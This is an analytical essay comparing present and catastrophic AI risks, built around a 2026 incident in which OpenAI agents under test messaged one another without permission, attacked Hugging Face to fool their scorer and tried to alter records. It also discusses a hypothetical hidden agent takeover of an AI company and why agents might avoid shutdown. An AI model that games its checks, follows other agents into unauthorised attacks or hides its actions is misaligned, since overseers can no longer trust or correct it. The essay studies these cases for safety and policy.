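In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which can take a long series of actions on their own, and intended them to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

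Most of the agents' attack on Hugging Face seems to have been an attempt to find out how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Investigators concluded in August that the agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed from reading about the test that the scorer would reject answers obtained in an unintended way. Greenblatt's (2026) summary adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort was pointless because its own version of the scorer never made the check that the agents were trying to get round. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents seemed to have been looking for the test answers, and included OpenAI's statement that they had no malicious intent.

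The investigators inferred these aims from what the agents did and from their written reasoning, which may not reveal everything behind the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removal. The conclusion about the main aim fits both the messages and the transcripts, and it is more secure than any claim about how many agents had which motive.

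Several findings support the claim of shared causes. OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. It compares the incident with a well-known experiment from about a decade earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to clean it up again has the same fault. A more capable system with this fault can do more damage, and in 2026 one harmed another company.

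OpenAI also traced the large failure back to smaller ones. During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents tried more and more often to find hidden files or the code that graded them, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The first signs came before July. An internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings.

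But the boat race would not have led anyone to expect 700 agents to cooperate. OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of training in which it let agents work together, and says the agents adopted one another's goals. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent told it to. Others read the messages and refused to take part. A researcher who studied agents only one at a time could have missed all of this.

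OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during this test also depended on the setting, and could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran a model with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. This is reassuring about the public product, but it is also a new version of Steinhardt's fourth defect, since behaviour in one setting was a very poor guide to behaviour in another. METR wants outside investigators to look more deeply into causes after such incidents, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists among its questions whether the misbehaviour emerged suddenly.

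It is harder to say whether the incident was a step towards catastrophe. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) gave her personal view that it felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She pointed to the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their attempts to alter records of what they had done. She thought that after another jump of that size, agents might try to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company, bring later models into it and gradually gain control of the company's work. She expected agents to be able to sustain such an operation within about six months.

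Readers of her essay were divided. One asked how a takeover would happen. Another suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that hiding information had become useful for that. Both are reasonable replies to "halfway", because nobody knows how far AI is from the outcome Cotra fears, or whether it is heading there. The agents were being tested on hacking, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and many tasks had no known solution. An agent trying to get a passing score also has no obvious use for power after the test, unless keeping it becomes the surest way to get the score. The incident is therefore strong evidence that an old fault can become more dangerous as AI becomes more capable, but much weaker evidence that the fault will lead to catastrophe.

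### When small harms add up

Present harms might also lead to catastrophe by accumulating. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society until a trigger, which may be modest, causes an unrecoverable collapse.

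Suppose AI-generated propaganda undermines trust in elections, surveillance undermines trust in the government, and automated cyberattacks keep disrupting banks. A country might survive any one of these, but after years of all three, an ordinary financial crisis might bring down institutions that would once have coped with it, and the failure might spread to other countries. Kasirzadeh hopes this view can reconcile people who now talk past each other. She cites Geoffrey Hinton, who told CNN in 2023 that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms Gebru studies could contribute to the outcome Hinton fears.

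Harms do not just add up, though, because institutions also repair damage. Families in the Dutch benefits scandal received compensation, although it was slow and incomplete. Because of repairs like this, the number of scandals is not a measure of danger. The accumulative hypothesis holds only if disruptions do damage faster than societies can repair it, almost everywhere. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other researchers to find where the critical thresholds lie. Until someone does, the hypothesis gives a reason to watch for connections between harms, but no way to tell how close a collapse might be.

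Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a different process that could happen without a sudden collapse or any AI plotting against people. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems depend on people. By their figures, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Shops stock coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work.

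Earlier machines took over particular tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know what to calculate. If AI could do that and nearly all other mental work, companies that kept humans making decisions would lose business to companies that did not. Less money would go to workers, who would have less influence through spending and strikes. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could spend their growing wealth on politics and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the process.

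Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have less and less say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in a world that is rich on paper. Both outcomes could arrive during an economic boom, while Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a breakdown. The difference matters because gradual accounts assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose power, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both theories. That assumption might hold in a boom. But chip factories and data centres depend on working markets and governments, so a society that was falling apart might stop building more capable AI well before it had fully collapsed.

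A lasting fall in labour's share of income while the economy grew would be evidence for gradual disempowerment. The recent employment gap among young Americans in exposed jobs is much narrower evidence, and the gap may close. The theory also depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly all work. If companies and governments still need people for some essential tasks, those people keep some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the effect of needing human labour is hard to recognise because every society so far has needed it. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Some depend little on taxing their citizens, but they still need soldiers, police and officials. So even for the gradual route, the failures seen so far give little evidence about what would happen once human labour was no longer needed.

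### The case against continuity

Some dangers may appear only above a certain level of capability. Researchers who test a model too weak to deceive them learn little about whether a stronger one would try. If the stronger one then passes the test, they may not know whether it is safe or has learned what they look for. Cotra raises a version of this problem when she notes that the Hugging Face agents concentrated on fooling an automatic scorer, and that later agents might hide from human investigators instead. Hiding from investigators would make the later danger worse and make present failures less useful for predicting it.

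Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether anyone has given good reason to expect the catastrophe. He accepts Bostrom's point that power would help many agents get what they want, but says it doesn't follow that they will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

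Thorstad concedes that developers will probably build systems with somewhat wrong values. But a system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to have very little objection to disempowering humanity, or want something else strongly enough to do it anyway. Thorstad thinks the known examples fall far short of that. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become rarer and narrower as developers train systems on a wider range of situations, though he offers no measurements to support this. He did ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would give every living human tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds.

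The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to take much comfort from that answer. One of the agents wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorised, then added that it might still lead to a solution. What a model writes about ethics in a short conversation shows what it has learned about ethics, but not how it will act when it keeps failing at a scored task. Still, the incident does not refute Thorstad's main objection. Some agents attacked a company for a test score, but that does not show that they would sacrifice humanity for one, and others refused even to attack the company.

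In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument mathematically by studying an imaginary agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They defined a state's power, roughly, as the future reward the agent could get by following the best plan from there, averaged over the goals it might have. They proved that, for most ways of distributing the rewards, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer. Being switched off leaves no further options, so most of these agents would avoid it.

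Thorstad gives an example with eight states, in which an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. That agent shuts itself down. If we shuffle the eight values among the states in every possible way, shutdown gets the 3 in only one-eighth of the arrangements. Thorstad objects that we learn little about real agents from such shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but his upbringing did not assign them at random, and training does not assign an AI's values at random either.

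He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones, in which the agent can do nothing but count different sheep. This network offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most agents would choose to enter it and stay. If real agents would do that, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But a clever agent might see that all the sheep are much the same, in which case counting options is a poor way to predict what clever agents do.

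This is a good objection to using the theorem as evidence about trained systems. It does not show that those systems will be safe, because an argument can fail even though its conclusion is true. We need experiments to find out what values training produces.

### Does work on one risk reduce the other?

Some work helps with both kinds of risk. After the incident, OpenAI began to expand training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task and either stopping or asking for clarification. This helps a customer whose coding assistant might otherwise fake a result, and it would matter even more in a system that could do greater damage. Dan Hendrycks, lead author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, argued in the Alignment Newsletter that the safety community would fail to grow if its members ignored present concerns or sneered at people whose work was useful for both present and later safety.

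Even when a present failure and a later one share a cause, the same fix may not work for both. OpenAI had invested heavily in finding and blocking reward hacks, and the hacks it found became more complex as its models improved. Blocking known hacks improves the current product, but a more capable system may find one that nobody has thought of.

Gradual disempowerment is harder still to address in this way. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it, because every system could do exactly what its owner wanted while people as a whole lost influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places much of the remedy outside the laboratory, in managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people can meet their basic needs. Better engineering could even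 speed the process up, because a company will hand over more work to an agent that never cheats than to one that sometimes does.

The two concerns conflict most plainly over open weights. When a company publishes a model's weights, the parameters learned in training, anyone with suitable computers can download, run and change the model.

Open weights help with many present harms. Researchers who suspect a model of bias can test it as often as they like without asking the company, and the company cannot change it halfway through their study. A hospital can run the model on its own machines instead of sending patient records elsewhere. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt the model to it. Open weights also address a central worry in AI ethics by leaving fewer people dependent on the decisions of a handful of firms.

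The same freedom makes catastrophic misuse harder to prevent. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for attackers, block their accounts or withdraw the model. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Nobody could quarantine weights that strangers had already copied to thousands of computers. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards with further training, as researchers did in 2023 to Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200.

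Steinhardt warned in 2015 that controlling the spread of AI would be very difficult because, unlike nuclear weapons, it needs no particular raw material. He was only partly right, because training the largest models takes scarce chips, which governments can restrict. But running a finished model takes far fewer. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks, but the models it assessed were much weaker than those of 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon match the capabilities of the models in the incident. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells access to closed models, but its prediction could still be right.

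In the debate over open model weights, people do not always take the side their main concern would suggest. Some who care most about present harms favour restrictions, because anyone can use an open image model to make sexual pictures of real people. Those who fear gradual disempowerment have reasons to support and to oppose open weights, which spread control over AI more widely but also help companies replace workers sooner. Developers can compromise by giving approved researchers access to a closed model, although a company that approves its own inspectors may exclude those most critical of it.

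The risk a release adds also depends on what people can already download. If an equally capable model is freely available, withholding another one protects few people and still deprives researchers of a model to study. But the first open model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon would add a new risk. Its developer could not take it back, and might not learn that it had this ability until after the release.

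## Weighing certain harm against uncertain catastrophe

A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights can name many of the benefits in advance, because hospitals and outside researchers already use open models. But it can't know whether anyone will ever use this one to start a pandemic. People often compare a certainty with a possibility by multiplying the size of each harm by its probability to get the expected harm. By this measure, a disaster can matter a great deal even if it will probably never happen.

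Suppose faulty AI software kills 1,000 people a year for twenty years, and there is also a 2% chance that AI will cause a disaster in that time that kills a million people. The expected harm over the twenty years is 20,000 deaths in both cases, but the actual death toll from the disaster risk will be either zero or a million.

The two harms are equal only if the chance of disaster is 2%. If the chance is really 0.2%, the expected toll falls to 100 deaths a year and the software is ten times worse, while at 20% the disaster is ten times worse. Informed people disagree about the risks of AI by far more than this.

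The best way to spend money depends on how easily each harm can be reduced, as well as on which is larger. Take the lower figure, 0.2%, and a donor who can afford one of two projects. The first would repair a minor fault in the software and prevent 2% of its deaths, or 20 a year. The second would halve the chance of the disaster and prevent 50 expected deaths a year. The donor would do more good by funding the second, even though the disaster is the smaller harm. But if a simple patch could prevent half the software's deaths, it would save 500 people a year. No work on the disaster could match that, because the disaster accounts for only 100 expected deaths a year.

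The donor will also find it easier to tell whether the software project worked, because someone can count the deaths before and after the patch. If the other project cuts the chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, the next twenty years will almost certainly look the same as if it had failed. Researchers can measure a proxy, such as how often a model gives useful answers to questions about dangerous viruses, but then they have to judge how closely it tracks the chance of disaster.

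Small risks also add up. Suppose AI could cause a disaster in five unrelated ways, each with a 2% chance. The chance of avoiding any one of them is 0.98, so the chance of avoiding all five is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. That leaves about a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster. Someone who dismissed each of the five as too unlikely to matter would be ignoring a combined risk of nearly one in ten.

That calculation only works if the risks are independent. If all five had the same cause and could only happen together, the chance of at least one happening would still be 2%. The risks from AI probably lie between these cases. Reckless competition between developers, for example, could make several kinds of disaster more likely.

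### Price's low bar

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that we can know a risk deserves attention without having a precise figure for it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), he states the rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering and asked for discussion of "actual risks" instead.

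Price starts by comparing the harm done by different mistakes. Emergency room doctors treat many people who turn out to be well as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price takes these examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. With existential risk, a false alarm wastes effort, while a missed warning could kill eight billion people. He concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set the risk aside, who need to show that it is extremely improbable and should allow for the chance that they are wrong.

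Price uses spaceflight and aviation to consider how improbable an AI catastrophe would have to be. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a stricter standard from commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

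It's hard to know how to apply this number to AI. In aviation it is a rate per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The unit could be a new model, a year of development, or the whole future of the technology. Nobody could show that the risk from AI is below one in ten million for any of these units, and the same is probably true of several other technologies. Requiring developers to meet this limit before building anything would be close to a ban. But Price mainly wants to know when a risk deserves serious assessment, and a government can assess a risk without banning its possible cause.

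The obvious objection is that this reasoning could justify attention to any imagined disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a fortune the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the stranger keeps raising the sum until even a minuscule chance of getting it seems worth the wallet. Someone could play the same trick with catastrophes by inventing one so large that it would seem to matter however unlikely it was.

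Price accepts that the worry is reasonable and gives two answers. The first is that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, which would exclude the stranger in the story. The second is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so the problem doesn't arise here.

The appeal to expertise is weaker when experts disagree, and Price grants that there are major figures on both sides. He would give more weight to the side that fears the larger loss. But people who favour faster development can make the same argument. If AI might help scientists stop a terrible pandemic, slowing it down also carries a small chance of an enormous loss. Price's rule is then a reason to take both possibilities seriously, but not a way to choose which to accept. It is a good answer to someone who refuses to consider existential risk, but it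 doesn't help much in deciding how much money the subject should get.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Price's second answer depends on what the estimates are. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016. In one question, it asks them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The mean was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

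The mean is higher than the median because some respondents gave very high answers. If we think each respondent is equally likely to be right, we should use the mean, which makes the expected harm nearly twice what the median implies. If we suspect that the respondents with the highest answers weren't thinking carefully, the median is safer.

AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI research venues. It received 2,052 responses, or about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Nobody knows whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. As Portfolio notes, the survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because these companies now publish less at such venues. The answers also predate the AI agents of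 2026.

Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the estimated chance did not reach 50% until 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had a different complaint about an earlier round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions took the perspective of people who already feared catastrophe, and that some asked respondents to assume someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. That is a fair criticism of the questions that include this assumption, but the extinction question quoted above doesn't. In AI Impacts'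 *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, blames the survey's low credibility with some readers on misunderstandings of its method.

The survey also shows that researchers don't simply rank their worries by expected harm. Asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet the expected harm from a 10% chance of extinction would outweigh almost any harm from deepfakes. Perhaps the respondents thought extinction was more than thirty years away, if it came at all. They may also have given 10% as a way of saying they couldn't rule extinction out, in which case the figure shouldn't be used to calculate expected deaths.

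The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has asked similar questions of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Some of the superforecasters qualified on Good Judgment Open, an online tournament for forecasting world events. The institute now surveys both groups regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first three surveys.

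In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes, within five years, the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

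| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To combine the two columns into one forecast, we would need to know how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, reports that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but one reader objected that this figure may well misreport the experts' answers.

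The same survey covered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought this 62% likely by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were a little more pessimistic than experts about an event of this size, though their estimates of existential risk have tended to be much lower. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the two groups differed by a factor of roughly ten in the institute's 2022 tournament.

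### Catastrophe within five years

Most of these questions use dates that fit the idea that present harms are short-term and catastrophe is long-term, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered only the next five years. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. They considered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to misalignment. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

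The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. AI with dangerous capabilities was highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

The study defined "catastrophic" broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage to the United States in 2005, but few people would consider it as bad as a million deaths. If a million deaths and $100 billion are equally bad, each death counts for $100,000, while American regulators value preventing one at more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds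 may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

The panel may also have been more worried than other specialists, because its members chose to spend hours on a survey about the dangers of AI. The team invited 826 people directly or through other experts' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks or a public form on which people could volunteer. All participants had to show relevant experience. Because they rated only the risks in their own areas, the number of answers per risk ranged from 34 to 163. They specialized in the risks of AI but had no record of accurate forecasts to support their percentages.

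Combining the 18 risks as if they were independent would be a mistake. Eighteen independent chances of 10% would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because they never asked about the combined probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

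The probabilities are much lower when the threshold is stricter. The Delphi team compares its results with forecasting tournaments, including one that required 800 million deaths, and reports probabilities there of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Of the Forecasting Research Institute's two figures for the same date, 0.08% is within that range and 1% is somewhat above it. A million deaths would be terrible, but that is about one person in 8,000, far from a large share of the world's population.

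So the Delphi study is weak evidence that AI is about to threaten humanity's survival, but it does undermine treating catastrophe as a long-term matter. The experts could have assigned all their probability to lower levels of harm, but they left a substantial share on the highest level within five years. Some well-known safety researchers think far worse outcomes could come soon. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

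Most of the risks in the study included both certain harm and a possible catastrophe. False information already does harm every day, and the experts gave it a 12.8% chance of reaching the catastrophic level. Inequality and unemployment, which AI ethics researchers have studied for years, were among the five risks that stayed above 10% even with precautions. A programme to reduce one of these risks could prevent deaths or losses this year and lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2030.

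If a disaster may be only a few years away, that changes which precautions are worth taking. Research that will take fifteen years to produce results can't prevent a disaster that happens in four. Someone who believes the Delphi figures therefore has a reason to favour measures that work soon, such as securing vulnerable computer networks or monitoring how customers use a model.

### Can anyone know these probabilities?

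People know a coin's chance of landing heads because they have tossed many coins, but nobody has watched many civilisations develop advanced AI. Price replies that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to work from imprecise and disputed expert judgments. That is true, but people who forecast extinction from AI are reasoning about systems nobody has built, while the engineers were judging a part they knew well. The engineers could inspect the seals from earlier launches, and they had a specific reason to fear the cold.

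The wide spread of answers shows how little evidence there is to base them on. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 70%. In the example at the start, that range could justify giving AI research either none of the money for preventing the disaster or nearly all of it.

More discussion doesn't reliably narrow the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 generalist forecasters and experts in the field, some very concerned about the danger and others sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. Its paper, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, reports that the two sides began about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither moved much towards the other. They also looked for events in the next few years that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was likely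 to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

The two groups agreed more about the very long run. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. This question covered more outcomes, so the answers don't prove that the groups differed only about timing. But many of the sceptics evidently didn't think the idea of severe harm from AI was absurd.

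Close agreement wouldn't prove much either. Kauk put AI Impacts' question about extinction to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' answers. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that they are probably repeating an average of what people have written, shaped by their training. Similar answers from several chatbots may therefore not be independent opinions.

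Superforecasters have a record of success on questions resolved within months or a few years, but nobody has a record of forecasting the year 2100. Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. A forecaster who writes 0.08% may have no clear reason for preferring it to 0.8%, though the expected harm is ten times greater at the higher figure.

Governments still have to make a judgment, because one that spends nothing on catastrophic risk is acting as if the probability, or its power to reduce it, were close to zero. Officials can test how much their decision depends on the probability estimate. If a precaution is cheap and useful at both 0.1% and 10%, they can adopt it without settling who is right. If a policy makes sense only above 10%, for instance because it would delay valuable medicines for years, they need much better evidence than any of these surveys can provide.

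### Who bears the risk

Some people would reject a comparison of expected deaths even if the probabilities were known exactly. Suppose the 1,000 people killed by the software each year all come from a group of 100,000 patients. A patient who stays in the group has about a 1% chance of being killed by the software each year, and about an 18% chance over twenty years. A 2% chance of a disaster that kills a million people, spread over a world population of eight billion, gives each person a risk of about one in 400,000. The expected totals are equal, but each patient has a much stronger complaint than anyone who faces only the disaster.

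The complaint is stronger still if somebody else profits from the software. The Delphi experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. An expected total doesn't show that one group bears the risk while another gets the benefit.

Moral philosophers disagree about how much this should count. Contractualists judge a policy by asking whether any individual could reasonably object to it. Some look at the risk each person faces beforehand, and they would put the patients first. Others look at what actually happens to people. If the disaster comes, each of its million victims loses as much as each patient who dies, however small the odds were beforehand.

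The argument from fairness is also weaker when the possible disaster is extinction. A 2% chance of extinction gives every living person, including the patients, a 2% chance of death. That is less than the patients' 18%, but everyone faces it and hardly anyone has agreed to it. So a person who cares about how risks fall on individuals can put helping the patients ahead of preventing a disaster that kills a million, and still take existential risk very seriously.

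A related idea is that we owe more to victims we can identify. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save one named child but resist a tax that would prevent many anonymous deaths. This may be a bias, since an anonymous victim has just as much to lose. Identifiability also doesn't separate present harms from future ones, because we can't yet identify the people whom today's AI software will kill next year.

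A better reason to treat some identifiable victims differently is that somebody wronged them. The Dutch state owed money to the parents it had falsely accused of benefit fraud. It could not have justified refusing to pay by arguing that the same money would prevent more expected harm if spent on pandemic research. But most decisions about research funding don't involve debts to particular people, so this reason doesn't show that present harms should take priority in general.

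### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He thought the greater difference was between the two wars, because survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity might have a very long future. Most people would instead say that the greater difference is between peace and the first war.

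Suppose 100 million people would be born every year for another thousand years, or 100 billion in all. A 1% chance of extinction then means 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, plus a billion expected lives that never begin. If those future lives count as much as ours, they far outweigh the expected deaths, and assuming a longer future widens the gap.

One objection is that a person who never exists hasn't lost anything, so extinction harms only the people who die in it. Another is that we should give less weight to later events. At a discount of 1% a year, a harm a century away counts about 37% as much as the same harm today, and one in 500 years counts less than 1% as much. Discounting may be reasonable for money, because people can invest it. It's harder to defend for suffering, because the date of somebody's birth doesn't change how much an injury hurts. If those people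 may never exist, we can account for that in the probability of the harm.

The two objections have different consequences for people who study lasting injustice. Someone who accepts the first can still care about a child born in 2080 into a society that AI has made permanently unequal, because that child will exist and suffer. A steep discount would reduce concern for that child as well as concern about extinction in the distant future. The first objection therefore serves AI ethics researchers better if they want to resist arguments based on enormous future populations.

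If a catastrophe could happen soon, though, the case for attending to it doesn't depend on counting future people. A catastrophe that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold would kill at least 800 million people. Even the slow scenario's 0.08% chance by 2030 gives at least 640,000 expected deaths, and the rapid scenario's 1% gives at least eight million, almost all of them people who are already alive. To reject this conclusion, a sceptic has to dispute the percentages or show that nobody knows how to reduce them.

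## The argument that machine learning researchers should state their views

Disputing or defending those percentages requires some knowledge of how AI systems work. The people who build the systems know most about that, but in 2015 few of them had said in any detail what they expected. Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, thought they should. He had signed the Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter* that January, but the letter was so mild that readers could learn little about a signer's views from it. So he set out his own views in an essay, which he dates to June 2015 on his Stanford web page, and said he hoped other researchers would do the same.

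### The argument in steps

Steinhardt makes his case for speaking in only a few sentences of *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, and spends most of the essay on why learned models are hard to make safe. Spelled out, the case has four premises:

1. People are already debating the risks of AI and paying for research on them.
2. Without discussion, they are unlikely to find out which dangers are most serious or most likely, so they can't design research to prevent them.
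3. Machine learning researchers know things about the technology that other people in the debate don't.
4. Research that begins now can reduce many of the dangers.

Therefore, it would be useful for these researchers to say what they think about the risks, both short-term and long-term.

Steinhardt asked for more arguments "especially from academics with expertise in machine learning and AI". He thought AI researchers would be best at some parts of assessing risks, though he never states outright that they know more than others.

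Steinhardt concludes that discussion is useful, but doesn't claim that every researcher has a duty to join in. His conclusion also applies to sceptics, since a researcher who thinks the money is being wasted has as good a reason to speak as one who thinks there is too little of it. He declined to endorse the research agendas of the Future of Life Institute or of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though he called both a big step in the right direction. He wanted such groups to explain why their problems were worth working on, so that the best arguments and counterarguments could "rise to the top". This relies on an assumption beyond the four premises, that readers can recognise good arguments and are willing to change their minds.

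### A debate with or without researchers

Work on risks from advanced AI had funding by mid-2015. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million. Musk's gift of $10 million was about five times their combined annual budget. Researchers who stayed out of the discussion left others to decide which projects deserved the money.

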